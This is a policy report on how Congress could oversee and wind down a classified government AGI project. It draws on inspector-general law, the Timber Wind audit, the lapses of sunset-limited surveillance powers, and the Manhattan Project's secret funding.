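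| Where the project sits | Who inspects it | What the agency's head can block | When Congress hears of a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Defense Department IG | Audits, access and subpoenas | Within 30 days, with reasons up to 30 days later |
| Energy Department | Energy Department IG | Access to nuclear secrets and intelligence | Within about 37 days |
| CIA | CIA IG | Audits, investigations and subpoenas | Within seven days |
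| Program under the director of national intelligence | Intelligence Community IG | Audits, investigations and reviews | Within seven days |
| White House | No IG of its own | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The attorney general and the secretaries of Homeland Security and the Treasury have similar authority over their own IGs, so moving the project to one of those departments would not avoid the problem.

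A White House project would have the least inspection. The Intelligence Community inspector general can review only programs within the responsibility of the director of national intelligence. Jay Clayton holds that post and also leads the Super Intelligence Force, but the White House could argue that he leads the force in a different role, which would put it outside the inspector general's authority.

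If several agencies shared a project, more than one IG might be entitled to inspect it. The IGs would first try to agree on which of them should do so. If the Intelligence Community IG and a department's IG couldn't agree, the director of national intelligence and the head of that department would decide, and would therefore be choosing who inspected their own project. Congress could avoid this by naming one IG in the project's authorizing law and giving that person access to every agency and company involved.

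Congress could also limit the power to block audits, for example by letting the defense secretary delay an audit of the project for 30 days but requiring the president's signature for anything longer. ExecutiveGov reports that the House Intelligence Committee's bill for fiscal year 2027 would give the Intelligence Community IG law enforcement powers to investigate fraud and waste. Those powers would help catch a dishonest contractor, but they wouldn't help if the director had stopped the IG's audit.

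### Why GAO sees less of intelligence work

GAO's independence is much harder to undermine. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. GAO can normally sue an agency that withholds records, but not over activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The CIA's director can also account for some secret spending with a signed certificate instead of receipts. GAO gave up auditing the CIA in the early 1960s because it had too little access.

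In 2010 Congress told the director of national intelligence to write rules for GAO's access. The resulting directive encourages agencies to cooperate but generally keeps GAO from reviewing core intelligence work, such as collection and analysis. GAO could probably examine how an intelligence agency built a data center more easily than how analysts used the model inside it.

GAO has had more success with the Pentagon's secret programs. In the 1980s Congress repeatedly complained that the Pentagon refused to provide information about them, and auditors struggled to get their staff admitted promptly. GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (1992) found that the Pentagon's IG and the military's own auditors had since increased their oversight. The Pentagon did this under pressure from Congress and others, which suggests that members can improve access without a new law.

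### The audit of Timber Wind

In 1987 the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, which worked on defenses against nuclear missiles, began developing a nuclear-powered rocket to intercept them. It ran the project as a special access program called Timber Wind, budgeted at about $139 million over five years. Only 100 people knew the project had started.

Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists learned about Timber Wind from someone with access to it. In September 1991 he wrote to the Department of Defense's inspector general (IG), alleging that officials had used secrecy to avoid public scrutiny and had misled Congress. The IG's staff, with help from an engineer, examined the program's tests, contracts and classified budget documents. *The TIMBER WIND Special Access Program* (1992), the IG's report, concluded that officials had not adequately justified the special access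 restrictions.

Officials had given three reasons for the restrictions in 1987: to hide the link between the reactor and missile defense, to prevent the Soviet Union from copying the work, and to gain a technological lead. The auditors found all three weak. The missile defense mission was public, and unclassified studies of the reactor technology went back to 1956. The organization's director expected a working engine within three to five years, but experts estimated that the technology needed 17 years to mature.

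The auditors asked why the existing system for protecting nuclear secrets was not enough, since the same organization had used it for an X-ray laser. Pentagon officials replied that they had examined this question closely, but could produce no documents to show it. Some officials had also worried that the project might appear to violate the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the auditors rejected as a reason for secrecy.

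The restrictions had limited debate over whether the rocket would work, how much it would cost and whether it was safe. Even after the special access program ended, officials kept hiding its connection to the technology, and the auditors found that they did so to avoid embarrassment.

However, the auditors did not support all of Aftergood's claims. They found no improper tests, and they found that three committee staff members had clearance for the program and that committees had held hearings on it. Officials also persuaded them to drop a suggestion in the draft that the program might have broken the Atomic Energy Act. This makes the audit more convincing because the auditors corrected a mistake but kept their main finding despite the Pentagon's objections.

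The audit shows that an IG can examine a special access program and publish an account of it. But the audit came too late to affect most of the work. In January 1991, an outside scientific review that Congress had ordered in 1988 recommended ending the special restrictions. The organization decided to lift them that May, four months before Aftergood's letter. The IG's report came out in December 1992, more than a year after the organization had stopped paying for the research.

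The audit took over 15 months from complaint to report, and an AGI project could advance a long way in that time. If AI time horizons doubled every four months, they would grow about 14-fold. The first IG audit would also have to begin without a leak to prompt it, so Congress should set a date for it in the authorizing law.

An IG could ask the same questions about an AGI project's secrecy that the auditors asked about Timber Wind's. Researchers have published many of the methods behind frontier models, and the public would know that the United States wanted to build AGI. Officials would have a strong case for hiding the weights and how they were secured, but would need a different argument for hiding the project's cost or that a model had failed a safety test.

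### What happens when the president fires an inspector general?

The president can fire an IG for any reason but must follow a procedure. Congress strengthened that procedure in 2022 because Trump had fired two IGs in 2020 after losing confidence in them and had refused to give lawmakers a fuller explanation, according to The Washington Times (2025). The president must now give Congress 30 days' notice and a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons".

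On January 24, 2025, four days into his second term, Trump fired 17 inspectors general (IGs) with identical two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities". AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* reports that the firings included all but two of the cabinet departments' IGs. Agency heads then cut off the fired IGs' access to devices, networks and buildings.

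Eight of the fired inspectors general sued in February, including the Pentagon's, Robert Storch. They asked for reinstatement, back pay and a declaration that the firings had no legal effect. In September Judge Ana Reyes wrote that Trump had obviously violated the law, but she refused to reinstate them. She reasoned that losing 30 days of work was not irreparable harm, and that Trump could give proper notice and fire them again a month later.

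Reyes deferred the other requests and the question of whether the notice rule is constitutional. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* still listed the case as ongoing in summer 2026. By then the IGs had been out of office for well over a year, and the administration had nominated replacements for several of them, including Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, for the Labor Department.

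Reyes was waiting for the Supreme Court to decide Trump v. Slaughter, a case over Trump's dismissal of a Federal Trade Commission member. In June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 that Congress could not bar the president from removing the commission's members without cause. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that had protected them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

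Slaughter does not directly cancel the notice rule for IGs, because that rule delays a removal without restricting the reasons for it. But it makes stronger protection look unlikely. If Congress let the president fire an AGI project's IG only for misconduct, the president could cite Slaughter to challenge the restriction in court.

The ruling also threatens Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a board with binding power over training runs. A president who disliked the board's votes could probably replace its members. Birle (2026) reports in *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* that in November 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington was considering Trump's effort to remove members of two other government boards. Its decision could show how broadly judges will apply Slaughter.

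Lower-ranking officials may have more protection. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* describes a case about two immigration judges that could affect federal workers more widely. If Congress can still protect such employees, the people who test an AI model for the IG might keep their jobs even if the IG were fired.

Congress has already restricted who can take over from a fired intelligence IG. The IG's deputy normally steps in. The president can choose someone else, but that person must come from an IG's office, and the intelligence committees must get 30 days' notice with reasons. The president therefore can't easily put a political aide in charge of an ongoing audit.

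Congress could also use an AGI project's appropriation to discourage the president from firing its inspector general. The appropriation could bar new training runs for 30 days after the firing or until Congress received the required reasons for it, whichever came later. The president could still remove the inspector general, but doing so to stop an inconvenient audit would delay the project.

Control over an IG's funding can also threaten its independence. The president's budget must show how much each IG requested, and an IG can tell Congress if the amount the president proposes would seriously impede the office's work. But in October 2025 the White House budget office withheld money from the council that supports IGs across the government. Congress could make an AGI project's funds depend on the release of its IG's full budget, so that the White House could not withhold the IG's money without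 also stopping the project.

### Do special inspectors general work better?

Hastings-Woodhouse wants specialized auditors inside the project, in addition to standard government oversight. For several other programs, Congress has instead created a special inspector general. The law that set up the 2008 bank rescue also created its inspector general, so investigators started early. They helped stop $553 million in rescue money from going to Colonial Bank, which was involved in a large mortgage fraud. The head of the mortgage company behind the fraud was later sentenced to 30 years in prison. In total, the office's investigations, often conducted with other agencies, recovered more than $11 billion.

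Congress created the special inspector general for Afghanistan reconstruction in 2008, more than six years after the American invasion. The office grew to around 200 employees and identified at least $26 billion of waste, fraud and abuse in more than $140 billion of reconstruction spending. It warned for years that the Afghan army and police were weaker than they appeared. Officials kept funding them, and the Afghan government collapsed in August 2021.

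Both offices benefited from concentrating on one subject. An ordinary IG has to divide a limited staff among hundreds of programs, while a special IG can learn one program thoroughly and follow it across agencies. A special IG would suit an AGI project in which the Pentagon bought the chips, the Energy Department ran the data center and an intelligence agency used the model.

In 2017 the American military began classifying figures on Afghan forces that the Afghanistan office had been publishing. The office could still send the figures to Congress in a classified annex, but the public lost an important measure of how the war was going. After the withdrawal in 2021, the State Department and the American aid agency stopped cooperating with the office for a time, and it couldn't use subpoenas to compel them.

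Congress set different end points for the two offices. The bank rescue's IG was to continue until the government no longer held the assets it had bought or insured. The Afghanistan office was originally to close 180 days after unspent reconstruction money fell below $250 million, though Congress later set a fixed date in January 2026. A limit based on unspent money would be a mistake for an AGI project, because spending might fall once the data centers were finished, just as the government began to use the model widely. An AGI project's IG should instead follow the bank rescue's rule and stay as long as the government has the model.

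### What an AI inspector would need

Clearances should come first because outsiders can wait a long time for them. Anthropic's vetting for top secret work took 18 months. Congress could require the project to give a set number of the inspector general's staff access before its first large training run. Otherwise the inspector general might get access late, as the National Security Agency's own inspector general did with the agency's surveillance program after the September 11 attacks.

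The IG would also need three kinds of technical access. Logs would show who used the model and what it did, and the project should store them where neither its staff nor the model could change them. Full evaluation records would show which tests the project ran, including any it stopped or repeated until it got a better result. Access to the weights would let the IG's staff run tests that the project never tried.

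Existing law probably gives an inspector general (IG) access to the logs and test records, since it covers an agency's "records" and "other materials". The model's weights may count as materials too, but a right to see them does not clearly include a right to run the model, which takes many expensive chips. An IG who couldn't run the model would learn almost nothing from the weights. An authorizing law should therefore give the IG a share of the project's computing time and let the IG decide how to use it.

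An IG would have difficulty hiring AI experts. Under the 1978 act, an IG generally hires through the civil service, whose main pay scale tops out below $200,000 a year. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that. Congress let the Afghanistan office hire temporary staff under more flexible rules and could go further for AI. An IG can also pay private organizations to do studies, so outside evaluators could do some of the testing, as long as they were not also working for the company that built the model.

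Suppose the Frontier Computing Program had an annual budget of $20 billion, and its inspector general spent 0.5 percent of that on computing and employed 60 people at an average cost of $400,000 each, including benefits. The computing would cost $100 million and the staff $24 million, together about 0.6 percent of the program's budget. Recruiting 60 qualified people willing to work in a secure building would probably be harder than funding the office.

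### Would more inspectors mean more leaks?

Project leaders could object that every additional person with access is another possible source of leaks. The objection is stronger for AI than for most secret programs, because stolen weights could give another country the model. An inspector who could see the whole project would also be a better target for foreign spies than an engineer who worked on one part.

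Sixty inspectors would be a small addition to a project with thousands of employees and contractors, though, and they would not all need the same access. Those who examined contracts would not need to see the model weights. Those who tested the model could do so on the project's computers, in its secure rooms, without being able to copy the weights. The project could record everything they did, as it should for its own engineers.

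Oversight can also prevent leaks. An employee who trusts the IG has less reason to go to a reporter. Someone with access to Timber Wind leaked its secrets to Aftergood before the IG's audit began. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, but a program known to only 100 people can still leak.

The IG's reports would also need protection, because a list of the project's security flaws would help a thief. Timber Wind's auditors handled their draft as a special access document until the Air Force reviewed it and found nothing classified. An AGI project could follow the same procedure, but the director should not make the final decision about what the IG may publish. If the director and the IG disagreed, the IG could send the full report to the committees at once and argue about the public version afterward.

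## Do sunset clauses and termination votes stop programs?

An inspector general can warn Congress that an AGI project has become dangerous or pointless. Congress can then vote to terminate the project or let it expire under a sunset clause, but parts of a program often survive either one.

### What can expire?

A sunset clause can cover a program, a legal power, an oversight body or money. When one of them expires, the others may continue.

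| What expires | Example | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Program | National AI Initiative, due to end in 2031 | Each agency's own AI work |
| Legal power | Priority ratings under the Defense Production Act | Existing contracts and funding |
| Oversight body | Independent counsels, who investigated senior officials until the law lapsed in 1999 | The offices they were meant to police |
| Authorization of funding | Hundreds of programs every year | The programs, if Congress still pays for them |

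The law creating the imaginary Frontier Computing Program could end the program on September 30, 2031, without ending its work. If the program's money came from a general appropriation for advanced computing, the energy secretary might be able to move the staff to another office and continue training the same model. Money often remains available for years. GAO reviewed 258 accounts in the 2023 spending act and found that 156 still had money that agencies could commit in fiscal year 2026 or later, totaling about $20.9 billion. An effective sunset would therefore have to end the training itself, in any office, along with the money and legal powers behind it.

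### Why Congress can't end a program by itself

For about fifty years, Congress often gave officials powers but kept the right to cancel their decisions without the president's agreement. One law let either chamber overturn a decision to spare someone from deportation. In 1975 the House used this law against Jagdish Rai Chadha, a former student from Kenya whom an immigration judge had allowed to stay.

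In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the House could not overturn an executive branch decision by its own vote. To change people's legal rights, Congress must pass the same measure in both chambers and present it to the president, who can veto it. In dissent, Justice Byron White counted nearly 200 legal provisions that the ruling would undo.

Congress therefore could not authorize a committee to close an AGI project, or both chambers to close it by a resolution that never went to the president. The ruling also casts doubt on whether requirements for committee approval of reprogramming legally bind the Pentagon. Agencies usually follow such requirements because the same committees write their next budget.

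Congress can still require a new law before a project takes its next step, as Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would for changes to its computing threshold. *Chadha* allows this because the president takes part in enacting laws.

### Counting the votes

Suppose the president wants the Frontier Computing Program to continue, and all 435 representatives and 100 senators vote. The table compares a law to end the program, such as a joint resolution of disapproval, with a law to renew it under a sunset clause.

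| | Law to end the program | Law to renew the program |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs to pass it | Opponents | Supporters |
| House | 218 votes, then 290 after a veto | 218 votes |
| Senate | 51 votes, or 60 to overcome a filibuster, then 67 after a veto | 51 votes, or 60 to overcome a filibuster |
| Who can block it | The president, with 146 representatives or 34 senators | 218 representatives or 41 senators |

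If 250 representatives and 60 senators opposed the program, they could pass a law to end it but could not override a veto. Under a sunset clause, the opponents in either chamber could end it alone by blocking its renewal. A president who wanted to end the program could also veto the renewal, and supporters would then need two-thirds of each chamber to override.

In 2019 Congress voted to end a national emergency but could not override the president's veto. It had given Trump $1.375 billion for barriers on the Mexican border, much less than the $5.7 billion he wanted, so he declared the emergency to use military construction money. The House voted 245–182 to end it, and the Senate agreed by 59–41. Trump vetoed the resolution. On March 26 the House voted 248–181 to override him, 38 votes short of the 286 needed with 429 members voting. Another attempt that autumn failed in the Senate.

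Either chamber could have ended the emergency if it had needed a new law to continue and members had voted the same way. National emergencies expire after a year unless the president renews them, which doesn't require Congress's approval. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let the two chambers end an emergency without the president's signature, but Congress changed this in 1985 because of *Chadha*.

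Under the Nunn-McCurdy rule, officials readily certify that programs are still necessary. An AGI law could have the same weakness if it let the president or energy secretary renew the project with such a certification. A sunset gives Congress the final decision only if renewal requires a new law.

### Programs that outlive their authorization

The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) counts 1,447 authorizations of funding that had expired before fiscal year 2026. Congress still provided $494 billion that year for activities covered by 512 of them. The total was similar in the two previous years, at $500 billion in 2025 and, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Zombie Programs and a $500 Billion Oversight Failure*, $516 billion in 2024.

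These figures show that an expired funding authorization rarely stops a program that Congress wants to keep funding. The Congressional Budget Office notes that the House and Senate have often waived their rules against such spending. The other 935 activities may also have continued, using money that the office didn't identify.

The figures are weaker evidence against sunsets in general. In these cases, guidance about how much to spend expired, while the law that created the program often had no end date. If Congress barred the Frontier Computing Program from training models after September 2031, a later appropriation might still revive it, but members would have to make clear that they meant to. An AGI law could reinforce this by stating that no general appropriation counts as a renewal. A later Congress could override that statement too, but it probably would not do so by accident.

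### What happened to Section 215

Surveillance laws are a closer comparison, because they give secret agencies powers that expire. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed in 2001, let the FBI obtain business records and other "tangible things" for intelligence investigations. The National Security Agency (NSA) also used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, when the section was due to expire, and renewed the rest of the section.

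The section lapsed again in March 2020. Both chambers had passed versions of a renewal by May, but Trump threatened to veto it and House leaders dropped it. The lapse left the FBI with an older version of the power that covers only a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car rental companies. The sunset worked, but it had a large exception that let agents keep using the expired power, with no end date, in investigations that had begun before the deadline or for offenses committed before it.

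The narrower phone records program that replaced bulk collection cost a lot and produced little, and the NSA stopped using it before the program's legal authority lapsed. The lapse therefore didn't end an active program that the agency was fighting to keep.

### What happened to Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act was a harder test of sunset clauses. It let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target, and agents could later search the results for messages to or from Americans. The government told reporters that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relied on Section 702, according to Michigan Public (2026).

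Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, the last time for only two years. Many members wanted agents to get a warrant before searching for an American's messages, and in April 2026 Republican rebels defeated a five-year renewal and an 18-month one. Congress then extended the deadline from April 20 to April 30 (Broadband Breakfast, *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline*, 2026), and later by about six more weeks.

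Between those extensions, the House approved a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. To win over reluctant Republicans, Speaker Mike Johnson had attached a ban on a government digital currency. KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026) reports that the Senate's Republican leader had repeatedly rejected that ban. The Senate refused to take up the bill on June 5, by 52 votes to 47. Six days later the House also rejected a three-week extension. Locke Step, in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter, puts that vote at 198 to 218 and attributes most of the opposition to Democrats who objected to Trump's choice of acting intelligence director.

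Section 702 of FISA lapsed on June 12, 2026, but surveillance under it continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that court authorizations issued before the repeal remain valid until they expire. The court had approved the latest authorizations on March 17 for one year, so the agencies could keep collecting for nine months after the lapse. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Jay Clayton, by then director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection.

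Companies also had to keep cooperating. In 2008, Yahoo refused to obey an order issued under an earlier surveillance law that had since expired, but the surveillance court ruled that the order was still valid, according to the Brennan Center. Companies that comply are still protected from lawsuits.

This arrangement prevented an unintended lapse from abruptly cutting off intelligence, but it also took most of the pressure off Congress. A month after the lapse, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found lawmakers in no apparent hurry to act. The sunset may have more effect in March 2027, when agencies would generally need a separate court order for each target. Even then, the president might try to fill the gap by executive order. Two Senate committee chairs asked the administration in June to draft one if necessary.

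Section 702 was still lapsed in early December 2026, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Representative Jim Himes, the Democrat due to chair the House Intelligence Committee in January, urged Republicans to renew it before then. He predicted that a Democratic Congress would pass "a very different 702", according to Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026). His warning suggests that the lapse gave reformers more leverage, even though it did not stop the program.

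If an AGI law had the same transition rule, officials could approve a one-year training run the week before the project expired and continue it for almost a year afterward. Congress should keep security duties in force after the expiry date but cancel every training approval on that date.

### The program that Congress stopped funding

In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began Total Information Awareness, a program to find signs of terrorism by searching huge amounts of data, potentially including people's purchases and travel. Its head was John Poindexter, a former national security adviser involved in the Iran-Contra scandal. Members of both parties feared mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2003 Congress demanded a report and restricted use of the system. That September it removed the program's funding, and DARPA closed the program's office.

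In the same spending law, Congress let some of the tools continue for foreign intelligence, with the details in a classified annex. In February 2006, Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two of the main components had moved to a research group at NSA headquarters under the names Basketball and Topsail.

The vote stopped DARPA from building the system it had announced, a greater effect than most expired authorizations have. But most members of Congress could not easily tell how much of the work they had ended. A classified AGI project would be even easier to move to another agency, since a model's weights fit on a rack of drives. To end such a project, Congress would have to forbid any agency from continuing the training under another name, and apply the ban to the classified annex as well as the public law.

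### Do expiry dates make better laws?

Legal scholars disagree about sunset clauses. Jacob Gersen argues in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that temporary laws can suit new and uncertain problems, because Congress acts on what it knows and then decides again with better information. Temporary laws also give later lawmakers more influence, since anyone who wants the policy to continue has to ask them to renew it. His argument fits AGI well, because members voting in 2027 would not know what a model trained in 2030 could do.

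Rebecca Kysar is more skeptical. In *Lasting Legislation* (2011), she argues that temporary laws make planning harder, can hide a policy's long-term cost and give interest groups a recurring reason to lobby. The deadlines can also benefit members of Congress, because companies that depend on a renewal have a reason to donate to their campaigns. Companies in an AGI project would have billions of dollars at stake in each renewal, so they would have a stronger reason than usual to lobby and donate.

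Kysar's concern is a reason for holding fewer and better-prepared renewal votes. If the Frontier Computing Program came up for renewal every year, its contractors would lobby almost constantly. If it came up every two years, each new Congress would decide once on renewal, and members could still act sooner through the yearly appropriation.

### What would happen on the last day?

Closing an AGI project could leave behind a model that spies still want to steal and soldiers already use, whereas the unfinished work of an ordinary research program mostly becomes harmless when the program closes. The law should settle how the model will be protected and whether the military can keep using it before anyone knows whether Congress will renew the project.

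| What remains | On the expiry date | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Training stops and staff count and encrypt every copy | The government keeps them sealed until Congress decides whether to delete them |
| Staff | Researchers stop developing models | Guards, safety staff and the inspector general's team stay |
| Data centers | Large training runs stop | The government finds another use or a buyer, with limits on training |
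| Systems in use | Agencies may not add users or purposes | Each system closes by a set date, once a replacement is ready |

Deleting the weights would remove the risk of theft and the temptation to resume the project. It would also destroy evidence that investigators might need and a model that could help test defenses against similar models abroad. Congress let Section 702 lapse partly because of disputes over an appointment and a digital currency, which is a good reason not to make deletion automatic. If an AGI project lapsed by accident, Congress could reverse the lapse if the weights still existed.

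Sealed storage is also risky because a later president might order someone to unseal the weights. Congress could require keys from officials in several agencies and advance notice to the relevant committees, but a president might still replace the officials. Keeping the weights is therefore safer only if Congress can quickly find out that someone has unsealed them.

Companies might also hold copies of the weights. If the government had paid for a model through an other transaction and negotiated weak rights, the company might own the weights. The sunset could then amount to privatizing the project, because the government's role would end while the company continued training without the project's board or inspectors. To stop that work as well, Congress would have to put terms in the original agreement or regulate the company directly.

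If the program ended, the government couldn't lock away what the staff knew. Researchers would look for other jobs, most likely at AI companies, and secrecy agreements would do more to stop them from sharing documents than from using what they had learned. The government could pay some of them for a year or two to finish safety studies, write down how the model worked and help agencies replace it. This would also reduce the risk that the only people who understood a dangerous model all left at once.

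Deployed systems would need the most individual planning, because turning off a model that defends military networks could immediately leave them open to attack, while losing one that summarizes documents would be a nuisance. Before relying on a model, each agency should therefore have to prove that it can work without it. If nobody checked this until the project expired, supporters could argue that ending the project had become too dangerous.

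All of this costs money just when the project's appropriation ends. Without an appropriation, agencies may continue some work to protect life or property, so guards could probably stay at their posts, but they would have to wait for their pay. If the guards, a small technical staff and the inspector general's office cost $1 billion a year, two years would cost $2 billion, or 2 percent of the program's $100 billion five-year budget, not counting payments for canceled contracts. Congress could put that $2 billion in a separate account at the start and bar its use for anything else. No-year money usually weakens Congress, but it would be useful here because the guards' pay would no longer depend on renewing the project.

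### A date or a capability?

A fixed sunset date is hard to dispute and lets everyone prepare, but AI can change greatly before that date. If AI time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would grow 64-fold over a two-year authorization. A project might become alarming in its first six months and still have 18 months of legal authority left.

Congress could instead end the authorization when a model reaches a chosen capability, such as carrying out an AI research project without human help. This would tie the cutoff more closely to the danger. But a positive result would put the project's staff out of work, so they would have even more reason to delay or weaken the test than if it only triggered a report to Congress. The test might also become useless as models changed.

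A capability trigger would work better if it paused only large training runs until Congress passed a new law. Officials would have less to lose by reporting honestly if the rest of the project stayed in place. Congress could also require training to stop after any quarter in which the director did not sign a statement that every scheduled test had taken place and no model had reached the capability limit.

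Congress could not give the decision to one of its own committees, because of *Chadha*. GAO would be a risky choice. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not give the comptroller general, who heads GAO and whom only Congress can remove, the power to determine binding budget cuts. An executive official could make the decision, but the president might fire that official. The quarterly statement reduces this problem, because training would stop if the office were empty or a test were missing.

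Congress could combine the date and the trigger, as in Forethought's double deadline. It could also guarantee a vote on renewal within 30 days and limit debate, so that a filibuster couldn't block renewal. Supporters would then need 51 senators instead of 60, which would make renewal easier but also make an accidental lapse less likely. Each chamber could later change this procedure, since the Constitution lets it set its own rules.

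### Objections to a deadline

Supporters of a race with China would object to a public end date because it tells a rival when the American project might stop. China could try to hire the project's staff as the date approached, or simply wait. This is a real drawback, but Congress could renew the project early if the race looked close, and China can already follow the yearly fight over the American budget. The greater danger is a lapse that few members of Congress want. A 90-day grace period, in which staff could maintain models but not start large training runs, would limit the damage. Losing three months might still matter in a close race, so members who expect one have good reason to prefer a later date.

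Contractors would charge more, or refuse to build, if their work might end in two years. Staged funding could reduce this problem. Congress could make a long commitment only to the secure data center and fund training one large run at a time. The data center's builder would then be sure of being paid even if Congress refused the next run. Congress could also hold the renewal vote a year before the expiry date to give companies and staff time to adjust.

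With a year left and a doubtful renewal vote ahead, the director might also cut safety tests short to produce an impressive model. Congress could forbid new large training runs in the six months before expiry unless it had already renewed the project. It could also release money for each run only after the tests on the previous model were complete. The director might then rush earlier, so outsiders would need to check the test results throughout the project.

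The record of surveillance laws best supports the objection that renewal becomes routine. Congress renewed Section 702 three times before it lapsed in 2026. In November, Senator Mark Warner said that the only way to renew it that year was to attach it to another bill. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* reports that more than two dozen groups urged leaders to keep the renewal out of the defense act and other must-pass bills. If it were attached to the defense act, a member who wanted to end the surveillance would have to vote against the whole act. Supporters of an AGI project could attach its renewal to a must-pass bill in the same way.

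Routine renewals can still change a program. Congress ended bulk phone collection when Section 215 was about to expire in 2015. In 2024 it tightened the rules for FBI searches under Section 702, although it also widened the range of companies that could receive orders. Opponents of an AGI project might likewise win stricter testing even if they couldn't close the project.

Congress can't guarantee a separate vote on renewal, because a later Congress could put the renewal in any bill. Staged funding would at least give members another chance to intervene. If the defense act renewed the Frontier Computing Program for two years with little debate, appropriators could still withhold the $10 billion for its next training run until they had seen the results of the last one.

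## How did Congress oversee earlier secret programs?

Members of Congress can refuse to fund a training run only if they know they are voting on one. During the Second World War, most members funded the Manhattan Project without knowing what it was. Congress has since overseen secret work in several other ways, and official histories and declassified records from a few programs show how well each method worked.

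### The Manhattan Project

President Franklin Roosevelt began the atomic bomb project on his own authority. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), his approval of uranium research in October 1939 was the first of many decisions that led to the bomb. Two years later, he told his science adviser, Vannevar Bush, to find out whether the country could build a bomb and at what cost. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that Bush needed further approval from the president before starting production. Congress had no part in this checkpoint between research and production.

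The atomic bomb cost $2 billion, according to WGBH. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson (1945) wrote that officials had constant trouble getting the money from Congress while keeping the project secret. He explained that the War Department took the money from two broad accounts, one for the Army Corps of Engineers and one called "Expediting Production". In closed sessions, officials told a House appropriations subcommittee in general terms that the accounts had to be so large because of a secret project.

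In early February 1945, the second account ran short, and Patterson asked another House subcommittee to let him move other army money into it. He told them that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far and was vital to winning the war. He refused to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee raised no objection.

Historians differ on who in Congress knew about the Manhattan Project. Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, whose 1961 study is quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, described the chairmen of four committees as an informal joint committee that ruled on the project's requests. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* instead names the leaders of the House and Senate, who told other members that the spending was part of the war effort and should not be questioned. Patterson's memo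 better supports the second account. Patterson wrote that Secretary of War Henry Stimson had spoken to the Speaker and other leaders about a year earlier and should now also consult the chairmen of the appropriations committees. According to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, Congress unknowingly authorized $800 million for the project in 1944.

The War Department gave little help to members of Congress who noticed the Manhattan Project on their own. In June 1943, Senator Harry Truman's committee on waste in war spending asked about land purchases near Pasco, Washington, the future site of a plutonium plant. Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked Truman to leave the site alone. Truman agreed, on the understanding that Stimson took full responsibility, according to OSTI's *Harry Truman*, an Energy Department history. Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson recalled that the committee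 once decided to visit the site anyway, and that the department refused.

About 120,000 people worked for the project, and members of Congress were hearing rumors from constituents about waste and expensive housing. Representative Albert Engel, a House appropriator, was more persistent. Patterson had talked him out of visiting a site in early 1944, but on February 24, 1945, Engel said he had a duty to find out what the department was buying and would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson replied that he did not know the nature of the project himself.

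The House was due to debate the spending bill the following Wednesday. Patterson recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of the project's spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". He also suggested that congressional leaders choose two senators and two representatives, all known for their discretion, to visit the main sites.

Engel had some power because he could embarrass the department in a public debate a few days later. But he could have learned from the breakdown only whether the housing was too expensive, not whether the bomb would work or what it could do. Members who saw only the construction costs of an AGI project would have the same problem. Still, the offer shows that officials could reveal some of a project's costs without revealing its purpose.

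Congress could have ended the Manhattan Project by refusing to fund it, but few members knew which two accounts its money came from. Cutting those accounts would also have hurt the army's other wartime construction and production.

### A committee with almost complete access

Congress took much more control of atomic energy after the war. The Atomic Energy Act, signed by President Truman on August 1, 1946, gave the work to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it. The War Department had drafted an earlier bill, but the White House turned against it, partly because it would have severely limited the president's power to remove the officials in charge. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed AGI board would raise the same issue.

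The joint committee had nine members from each chamber, no more than five of them from the same party. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and every bill about atomic energy went to the committee. In 1954 Congress extended the duty to the Pentagon's atomic work and ordered all other agencies to give the committee any information it requested on the subject. The committee employed about 20 staff, while a 1946 law limited most committees to ten.

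Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years, but he did not learn how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them until he joined the joint committee in 1971.

The committee's legal right to full information was not enough to make it powerful. The Congressional Research Service notes that it already had this right from 1947 to 1949 but was fairly passive. It became much more assertive from late 1949 and was making policy by the later 1950s. Part of its strength came from experienced members who stayed for many years, since senators could serve on it without giving up another committee.

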